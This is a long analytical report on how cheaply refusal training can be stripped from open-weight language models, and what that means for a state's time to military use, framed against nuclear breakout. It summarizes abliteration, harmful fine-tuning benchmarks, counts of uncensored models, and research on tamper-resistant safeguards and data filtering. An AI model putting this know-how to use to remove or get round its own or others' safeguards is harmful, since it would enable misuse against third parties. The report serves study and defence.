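# Cheap removal of safety training from open-weight AI models and what it means for military breakout

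## What is a weaponization step, and why might AI lack one?

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Before releasing such a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals at little cost. Some people conclude that a civilian model is one trivial step from military use, that a developer's precautions do nothing to slow down a state, and that the only real point of control is the decision to publish the weights.

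The term "weaponization step" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the work that turns a civilian or latent capability into a usable weapon. Analysts in that field have spent decades asking how far a country with centrifuges and reactors is from a bomb, and much of their answer depends on this step. Whether AI has a similar step is disputed, so this section explains the nuclear case first.

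### From uranium to a weapon

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), build a device around it, and mount the device on something that can reach a target.

Most of the industrial plant needed for a nuclear weapon is for obtaining the fissile material. The Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists the stages for uranium: a state mines or imports the ore, mills it into a concentrate called yellowcake, converts that into a gas, and enriches the gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Light-water power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons need 90 percent or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough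 for one device. A state can instead make plutonium in a reactor and extract it by reprocessing the spent fuel.

Enriched uranium needs further work before it becomes a bomb. In an implosion device, conventional explosives compress the core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. Building one requires a workable design, a detonation system and the ability to cast and machine uranium metal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a viable design nor a suitable detonation system, and it may also lack experience with uranium metal. Delivery adds further requirements. US officials and the IAEA believe that the weapons programme Iran halted in 2003 was working towards a warhead for a specific ballistic missile, the Shahab-3.

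### What breakout time counts

In nuclear policy, "breakout" means only the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service uses the term this way and estimates the remaining weaponization work separately. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) follows the same convention. It puts Iran's breakout time at about 12 months for one bomb's worth of uranium under the 2015 nuclear deal, and under two weeks for five or six bombs' worth by late 2024.

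Intelligence officials also estimate the time to a finished weapon, and those estimates are quite different. The most recent ones came from anonymous sources in a May 2026 Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The table compares the public US estimates.

| Period | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Remaining weaponization work | Whole weapon | Reported by |
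|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 deal in force | at least 1 year | 1 year | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| March–April 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | no figure | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2023 | no figure | no figure | "several months" | Congressional Research Service |
| Before the strikes of June 2025 | probably under 1 week | no figure | 3 to 6 months | Congressional Research Service; The Straits Times |
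| After those strikes, to May 2026 | no figure | no figure | 9 months to 1 year | The Straits Times |

The 2015 row lists about a year for breakout and about a year for the device, but the total is also about a year because US analysts assumed Iran could enrich uranium and work on the device at the same time. The whole job would therefore take only as long as the slower task. By the spring of 2022, breakout had fallen roughly fiftyfold, from a year to about a week. Under the same assumption, a finished weapon would still have taken about a year, because work on the device had become the slower task.

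General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the 2023 figure without explaining his assumptions. The 2026 figure is also uncertain, because nobody outside Iran can check the stockpile. Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, in November 2026, that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites and that the IAEA could not establish where some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent had gone.

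Negotiators focused on the breakout timeline, a narrow measure with little bearing on the weapon itself, partly because they could bargain over it. Enrichment capacity and stockpiles can be counted, and a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the timeline also helped sell the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to give other countries time to respond to an Iranian move. The Congressional Research Service itself thinks that breakout is not an accurate measure of Iran's weapons capability. The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, while the US government long thought it more likely to use covert ones.

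The press uses "breakout" more loosely. Israel National News' *US report*, summarizing the same Reuters story, applied "breakout time" to the estimate of nine months to a year for building the whole weapon.

This report uses "AI breakout time" in the broad sense, to mean the time from a state's decision to use an AI capability militarily until it can do so. If a team can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, announcing an AI breakout time of one afternoon would be misleading, because most listeners would take the figure to cover all the work needed for military use. The Iranian figures for 2022 show how much longer the whole process can take than a single step.

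### Latency

Nuclear analysts use the term "nuclear latency" for the condition of a state that could build a bomb but has not. Pilat (2014), reporting on a Wilson Center workshop, describes it as possession of many or all of the necessary technologies, materials and expertise "without full operational weaponization". Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, compiled a dataset covering 1939 to 2012 and found far more cases of latency than of proliferation. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, considers a country latent once it has the expertise and infrastructure for enrichment, and adds that this need not amount to proliferation.

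Other researchers define latency as a length of time. The project summary *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines it as the effective time a state would need to reach a deliverable weapon, an estimate that includes the state's motivation and willingness to spend. This is close to the broad sense of breakout time above, which leaves out motivation because it is measured from the decision onward.

*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* includes, among the policy questions that depend on latency, whether new civilian nuclear programmes will make military breakout easier and more likely. People now ask the same about civilian AI. But latency only makes sense if a latent country still has work to do before it is armed. If AI has no such weaponization step, a country with a capable civilian model isn't latent in any interesting way, because it already has the weapon or something close to it.

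### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Training sets these weights. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI on the civilian and military uses of general-purpose models, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of data, much of it from the internet, through a task such as predicting the next word. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model using a much smaller and more focused dataset. In Hickey's example, a model that can recognize objects in general after pre-training might identify the movements of an adversary's missiles after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data.

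Fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training, so it costs far less. A newcomer can take a model that someone else paid to pre-train and fine-tune it for a different purpose.

Who gets to do that depends on where the weights are. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen those requests, keep logs, ban an account or withdraw the model overnight. An open-weight model is a set of files that the developer has published, as Meta did with its Llama models. Users run it on their own machines, where the developer sees nothing and can switch nothing off. (Open weights do not imply open everything: the training data and code often stay private.)

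Safety training comes after a model's main training and teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A refusal here means declining a request that the model could answer. A model that never learned any virology would also fail to help someone make a bioweapon, but it lacks the knowledge, so removing its refusals wouldn't help. When a model refuses, the knowledge is still in its weights. Safety training changes the weights, and a later change can undo it. Refusal removal means any method of undoing the effects of safety training, whether by altering the weights or by intervening in the model's internal activity as it runs.

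"Developer safeguards" here means all the measures a developer takes against misuse, both those it trains into the weights and those it runs on its servers. Nuclear agencies also use the word "safeguards" for their inspections, which are unrelated.

### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the case against relying on developer safeguards goes like this:

1. Released weights contain militarily useful capability.
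2. Refusal is all that separates that capability from hostile use.
3. A state can remove refusal at trivial cost.
4. So developer safeguards add almost nothing to a state's breakout time.
5. Nobody can recall weights after release.
6. So the release decision is the only chokepoint, the one place where anybody can still stop the capability from reaching a hostile military.

Premise 1 is easier to satisfy than it may seem, because "militarily useful" covers a lot of desk work. Hickey lists intelligence analysis, planning, decision support and cyber operations among the uses that states are exploring. Premise 3 is about states, which have engineers and computers, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a lone amateur could succeed.

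Premise 5 marks a sharp difference from the nuclear case. Iran's enriched uranium is a physical stockpile, probably at a handful of underground sites, and US officials have considered ground raids to seize part of it, according to The Straits Times. A raid could not retrieve a published model file, because copies sit on an unknown number of machines and each works as well as the original.

Premise 2 is a problem because it can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that refusal is the last obstacle the *developer* put in the way. A state that removes it must still do whatever work remains to turn a compliant model into a military system. The strong reading is that refusal is the last obstacle of any kind, so a model that answers every question is already the military capability, or so close to it that the difference doesn't matter.

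Step 4 needs only the weak reading. If removing refusal takes a state one day, refusal has delayed that state by one day, whether the rest of the work takes a week or five years. The claim that a civilian model is one trivial step from military use needs the strong reading, because it covers all the work between the two. Step 6 also needs the strong reading, at least for its word "only", because if months of conversion work follow the download, somebody might intervene during those months too. Measurements of how cheaply people can remove refusal are directly relevant to premise 3, but they cannot by themselves show that nothing else stands in the way. It is easy to confuse these two claims when the phrase "trivially weaponizable" is used for both.

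### The claim that civilian and military AI are inseparable

The strong reading therefore needs an independent reason to think that no work remains. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) offers a possible one. The paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions that affect how easily states can agree on restraint, and it places AI at the extreme end for dual use. It describes nuclear programmes as having "some separability" and AI research and development as "completely inseparable between civilian and military applications".

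Civilian nuclear power reactors use low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The separation is only partial, as Iran's case shows. The same centrifuges produce both kinds of uranium, and uranium enriched to 60 percent needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. Even so, inspectors can learn something about a programme's purpose by measuring enrichment levels and watching for a rise.

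Dasdan gives several reasons why AI has no similar step. The same models, training techniques and hardware serve both civilian and military purposes, and basic research advances both at once. Only the setting in which people deploy the technology differs. A ban on military AI would fail immediately, because every company would describe its work as civilian and no inspector could show otherwise. Developers can also train in secret and copy weights instantly. Dasdan argues that the incentives differ too. Nuclear weapons have purely military value and civilian nuclear power proved separable from them, whereas every advance in civilian AI "immediately enhances military capabilities". A state that wanted to halt military AI would therefore also have to give up the economic benefits of civilian AI.

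If all this is right, an inspector examining a set of weights would find no counterpart to the enrichment level. The strong reading then starts to look natural, because if the civilian and military versions are identical, there is nothing left to convert. However, Dasdan describes the source as a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, and its AI chapters concern future systems near or beyond human-level general intelligence. Applying its conclusion to the open-weight models that states can download today extends it beyond the systems those chapters discuss.

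Hickey starts from a similar worry but rates the parts of an AI system separately. The paper focuses on distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. General-purpose models are hard to distinguish because civilian and military skills overlap. A model used for customer support can be moved to intelligence analysis, and businesses and general staffs both want long-term planning. But distinguishability varies across the parts of the system. Hickey rates it very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software, and high for hardware.

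Hickey illustrates the hardware rating with the American Aegis missile defence system. In 2009, Hickey writes, Vladimir Putin could accept an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea because the system would have done little against Russian missiles, and Moscow could tell from its narrow capabilities whose missiles it was meant to stop. A general-purpose model would make that purpose harder to infer, since a model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict that of a long-range one, although the interceptors' range would stay the same.

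## How cheaply can refusal be removed?

Premise 3 is that a state can remove a model's refusals at trivial cost. The evidence is good for models of up to about 70 billion parameters (parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size). There is less evidence for open models with a trillion parameters or more, which are presumably the ones a military would most want.

### Why so little has to change

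Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to certain requests and leaves what it learned in pre-training largely in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models "already encode substantial harmful knowledge". So an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing, and doesn't need to teach it anything dangerous.

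*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies of what safety training does inside a model. In one, researchers found that a common form of safety training had left a model's capacity for toxic output intact, and that the model had merely learned to bypass it. In another, safety training had barely changed the weights. A third group estimated that about 3 percent of parameters are critical for safety and found that these are separate from the ones used for ordinary tasks. If these findings hold generally, someone can remove a model's refusals without disturbing much else.

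Developers also can't easily avoid the problem by building a model that knows less. Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, makes this point about terrorism in *Guardrails Under Test*, arguing that a system trained to reason like a chemist will understand explosives, and that the same competence makes the system worth building.

Someone who holds the weights can remove refusal in two general ways. They can briefly fine-tune the model to comply, or they can edit the weights directly without further training, a method called abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration"). Neither requires repeating the pre-training. If the developer also supplies a filter as separate software, the person running the model can leave it off.

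Hadley recounts earlier examples of cheap removal. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few dollars of fine-tuning could remove the safety behaviour from a commercial model, and Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 percent for less than $200.

### TamperBench

Early demonstrations like these used different models, methods and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Six kinds of tampering retrained the model on harmful material. Two fine-tuned it on harmless material, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last interfered with the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing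 the weights.

The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the results would have been misleading, because tampering can damage a model so much that it is of little use to an attacker even if it agrees to everything. When the researchers lifted the limit, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59 percent to 18 percent on the test.

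A second language model reads each of the tampered model's answers and scores its harmfulness from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Each of the six kinds of harmful retraining averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker would not have needed to find the best one. Fine-tuning on harmless material had a smaller effect, but it also made models more harmful with little loss of ability.

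Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had modified to resist tampering, and they also exceeded 0.74. The most effective of these lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the general-ability test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model.

Some models were already quite harmful before any tampering. One Mistral model's harmfulness score was 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards. Developers' ordinary post-training (the training that follows pre-training and includes safety training) had no consistent effect on models' resistance to tampering. In the Qwen family, post-trained models were slightly less harmful after tampering than versions without that training. In the Llama family they were more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they had stopped refusing.

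Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on two larger models. After harmful retraining, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. They tried a second kind of tampering on only one of the larger models, the Qwen, which scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen's 0.89. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and they cover only two larger models. Still, if size offered protection, one would expect the larger models to score clearly lower, and neither did.

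A score of 0.9 means that an automatic judge found the answers compliant, specific and convincing. The answers could still be wrong, and nobody tested whether they would help anyone do harm. The score also depends on the judge. With a different automatic judge, the average for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model under malicious tampering dropped from 0.85 to 0.76, although the broad pattern across models stayed the same.

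Removing refusals can make a model much more compliant without making it much more competent. Young cites an experiment in which it raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. This doesn't matter for premise 3, which is only about removing refusals, but it matters a good deal for the strong reading of premise 2, which holds that refusal is the last obstacle of any kind.

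The benchmark suits the question about states in one respect, because its scores measure what an attacker can achieve by trying many settings and keeping the best result, as a state's engineers could. An amateur who tried only once might do worse.

### Time and skill

TamperBench measures whether tampering works, but not how long it takes an ordinary person. The Financial Times (FT) tested this in May 2026, and its report appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The FT used free software and no specialist hardware to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. In tests that the FT ran with the AI safety company Alice, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 also produced code for stealing credit card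 details.

Google called this "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models before launch. Meta declined to comment.

This was a journalistic demonstration, and the article gives examples of answers rather than refusal rates before and after. It doesn't specify the computer or report whether the model had become worse at other things. It does show that the job no longer takes an expert. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that it once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for an average person. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, went further in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from the same month. He said that the work used to fall to a senior data scientist and that anyone with an internet connection and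 a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The newspaper's experience fits his account reasonably well, though a $400 laptop could handle only small models.

States could already hire a data scientist to remove refusal, and the work did not take long, so the new software mainly saves them a little time.

How much a state gains by removing refusals also depends on how often the model refused before. Hadley reports a pilot test in which 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, answered nearly 2,500 prompts about terrorist activity. Only 57 percent of the responses were full refusals. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to research, with the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Models refused about 80 percent of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those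 about operational security, planning and autonomous operations, which are closer to a military staff's daily work. Two of the models had already had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

### Altered models already in circulation

A state may not have to remove refusals itself, because other people have already done it for many popular open models and put the results online. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count, based on a search of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for entries published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search found 3,471 original models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the entries and no human checked its decisions, so the exact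 numbers deserve some caution.

Before November 2025, people published about 89 new original models a month. Over the next four and a half months, after the release of a free tool that automated the work, they published about 338 a month.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 examined on Hugging Face. The NPR story compares the number of abliterated models on the site in 2024 and 2026, leaving out models altered by fine-tuning. The Financial Times got its figures from the developer of the tool it had used.

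| Count | What it covers | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Hugging Face entries, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 11,598 models | Hugging Face, as of 2025, found by a different method | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| Over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in 2026 | NPR, in WXXI News |
| Over 3,500 models and 13 million downloads | Models made with one tool since its release in 2025 | The tool's developer, in The Irish Times |

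These figures overlap, so adding them up would count many models twice. The developer's figures are the hardest to check. 10a Labs attributes a little over half of new original models in the first months of 2026 to the tool, which suggests fewer than a thousand by early March. The developer's total of 3,500 in May might include repackaged copies, or production might have grown very quickly in the spring.

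Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use these models. The altered models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8 percent had more than 10,000. A few popular models account for most of the total. One person can also download the same model many times.

Altered models also vary in quality. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey of 8,608 of them by Sokhansanj, who found that they complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. A state that downloaded one at random might therefore still have to remove some refusals itself. It might also prefer to make its own version from the developer's original files, since a stranger's copy could contain other changes.

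The copies do support premise 5, that nobody can recall weights after release. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged models that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but the researchers report that copies remain elsewhere. If a website can't withdraw a stripped model by closing the account that published it, the original developer is even less likely to succeed.

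### What the model loses

Removing refusal usually does little damage to a model's performance on tests of general knowledge. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, a security company, and wanted a model that would carry out authorized hacking without refusing. They tested each model before and after editing on MMLU, an older and easier version of the test in TamperBench. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had the largest fall, 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other model's score changed by more than 0.006.

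But in many of the 24 models much of the refusal survived. The researchers had not adapted their approach to each model, and refusals fell by an average of only 8 percentage points for copyright requests and 22 points for misinformation, with other subjects in between. When a model still refuses most of what it refused before, its unchanged test score is weak evidence of how much complete removal would lower that score. The models whose refusals did collapse are better evidence, and they kept their scores too. TamperBench also supports this conclusion, since all its headline scores come from models that stayed within the 10 percent limit.

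Hossain and colleagues checked whether MMLU-Pro was a fair proxy for other abilities. They found that a drop of at least 10 percent on it usually came with a similar drop in mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction following. A state that wanted the model for demanding technical work would care about losses of that size, but it could reduce them by accepting a model that still refuses occasionally.

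There is some evidence that abliteration changes behaviour in ways knowledge tests can miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and abliterated versions of two models, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each version predicted, from the same briefing material, whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in a given week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and produced 21,600 predictions. Neither original model ever refused the task, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

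The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words that express uncertainty when required to criticize their own predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The altered models could still largely follow instructions. Every version answered in the required format, although the altered Gemma model named a specific event or price that would reverse its prediction 85 percent of the time, down from 95 percent.

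None of the versions predicted the market better than a coin toss, so the extra optimism can't have come from better judgement. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and both altered models came from the same producer. Other ways of removing refusals might not have this effect. But a planning staff that asked such a model how an operation was likely to go would have reason to worry that the answer was too optimistic, and a test of general knowledge would not reveal this bias.

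### The largest open models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. TamperBench's main results only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, and 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The best open-weight models are far bigger, and they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

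The largest model in these studies is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove its refusals about cybersecurity while keeping the others. On their own prompts, refusals in that field fell from 100 to 7 percent, and the model still refused every request for explicit content. On prompts from published benchmarks, the same edit reduced refusals about cybercrime only from 88 to 51 percent. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In Young's experiments, that method differed from a stronger automatic judge by an average of 7 points per model, which is too little to explain the gap between the two sets of prompts.

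Others have gone further with the same model, Kimi K2. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that its publicly available "uncensored" versions refuse between 0 and 20 percent of requests, whatever the subject. At least for this model, having a trillion parameters did not stop people from reducing refusals to that level.

In a comparison of 24 models, size was a poor predictor of how easily refusals could be removed, while the type of safety training and the model's architecture were better predictors. The standard approach did not work at all on Mistral Large and GLM 4.7, but it removed Llama 4 Maverick's refusals across all subjects. Results from small models are therefore more relevant to large ones than they might seem, though any particular large model could still prove difficult. If one fixed approach fails on a model, another may still work, as TamperBench's repeated trials suggest.

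Newer models are not consistently better at resisting the removal of refusal. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the pair and the removal method, the newer model kept from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

No source cited here gives a price for removing refusals from a frontier-scale open model of 2026. The closest figure comes from Hadetskyi and colleagues, who report using about 600 GPU-hours for their entire study of 24 models. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialized processors that run AI models.) At an assumed rental price of $10 per GPU-hour, that would cost $6,000, not counting salaries. Kimi K2 probably accounted for a large share of those hours, because it needed a server with eight high-end processors and over a terabyte of memory.

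This estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion for a state. If removal on a 2026 flagship model cost a thousand times the $200 it cost in 2023, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for a defence ministry. The server is not much of an obstacle either, because a military needs comparable hardware to run the model. Hadley makes a similar point about a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which an individual could not run at home. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", and it disappears once somebody with enough hardware hosts the model.

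Premise 3 could still fail at this scale if a model resists removal of its safety training or loses too much of its ability in the process. Hadley considers removal at frontier scale uncertain and says it can degrade performance in many cases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, on 27 July 2026, and whether releases of that size resist removal is "not publicly known". Removal may hardly matter for developing software exploits, since British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting this even with its safety training intact. For other uses, developers are best placed to find out whether their models resist, by trying to remove the safety training before release, but Hadley knew of no major open-weight release for which a developer had published such a test.

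## Can developers build safeguards that survive release?

Premise 3, that a state can remove refusal at trivial cost, is true of the safety training that developers use today. It would be false for a model whose safeguards nobody could cheaply undo. Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how much effort an attacker who has the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

Developers can try to make a model's refusals harder to remove, or they can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals does not expose it. Durable refusals would make premise 3 false. Leaving out virology, for example, would make premise 1 false for virology, because the weights would not contain the capability. Premise 3 would still hold, because a state could remove the model's refusals in minutes.

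### Claimed and measured durability

Developers add most safeguards after pre-training. Some train the model while simulating attacks on it. Others use circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Many of these methods are also meant to suppress knowledge the model has already acquired, an approach researchers call unlearning.

Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares what the inventors of defences report with what other teams find. The inventors often report that a defence withstood hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked, many defences failed within dozens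 of steps and the best lasted several hundred. Methods designed to resist tampering did no better. Those that lasted longer tended to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

The gap is real but somewhat narrower than it looks, because examples and steps are different units. If each batch holds 16 examples, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, which counts as "thousands". A claim of 50,000 examples would still go far beyond what independent testers have confirmed.

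One reason for the gap is that designers build safeguards against the attacks they have in mind. According to Casper and colleagues, defences that train a model against simulated tampering have each covered only a narrow class of attacks, and a safeguard that holds against one attack can fail against another. Results can also change with the attacker's settings, so the TamperBench researchers tested many of them.

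Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious.

### Filtering the training data

Since knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the best-known attempt to do this. They work at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

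They chose biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter removed every such document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the ones it classed as harmless, which reduced the removals there to about 5 percent. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

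The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The standard test for the missing knowledge has four options per question, so guessing should give 25 percent, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

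Next, they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training defences in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

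Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a document someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

The researchers also mixed documents rewritten to contain false biology into the training data. They expected this to protect the filtered models further, but it often raised the models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the test questions.

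### Which knowledge a filter can remove

In the later conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) compare their results with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic or generally harmful text, which did not consistently make models harder to tamper with. They think this is probably because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime. If so, filtering is of little use for making refusals durable, because there is no specific body of text to remove.

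Results vary within science too. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it covers an entire scientific or engineering domain and has failed for narrower topics. Another team found that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether a filter can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

This limits what filtering can do about military use in general. Most of the uses on Hickey's list, such as planning and intelligence analysis, depend mainly on general reasoning and broad knowledge. It is hard to see what a developer could filter out to prevent them without ruining the model for civilians. Filtering is much better suited to biological and chemical weapons, because the dangerous knowledge is specialized.

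### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow recovery?

When the first version of *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute this in an October 2026 reply, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They show that the absence of information at release does not guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps to restore a capability.

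Information here means mutual information, a statistical quantity that is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. If a developer excludes a set of harmful documents entirely from training, the mutual information between that set and the finished weights is zero. But the weights still determine how quickly the model learns, which mutual information doesn't measure.

One of their examples is small enough to work through. Suppose a model multiplies its input *x* by two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, so that its output is *abx*. The forbidden skill is to return *x* itself, which requires *ab* = 1. Now compare two versions of the model:

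- With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the right answer. Training adjusts each number according to how much a small change would reduce the error. Raising *a* reduces the error immediately, and a single step can take *a* to 1, which completes the skill.
- With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, the output is also always zero. But a change to either number alone has no effect, because the other is still zero. Ordinary training therefore never gets started.

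Both versions behave identically at release and reveal equally little information, but one recovers in a single step while the other never recovers. A guarantee based only on missing information would have to cover both, so it could never ensure that recovery takes more than one step.

Many different sets of weights for a large model produce exactly the same outputs, but some can be trained faster than others. If an attacker can cheaply convert a slow set into a fast one, the developer has to judge the defence by how quickly the fast set can be trained. Even if the developer excludes harmful documents from the training data, some of what the model learns from harmless ones may help it learn the forbidden subject later.

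Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves a model's outputs unchanged and requires no additional data or training. Then they fine-tuned each version three times, for 293 steps each time. The table gives the median number of steps each version took to reach 60 percent accuracy on the training examples, followed by its average final accuracy on those examples and on held-out test examples.

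| Model | Steps to 60% | Final accuracy, training examples | Final accuracy, held-back examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
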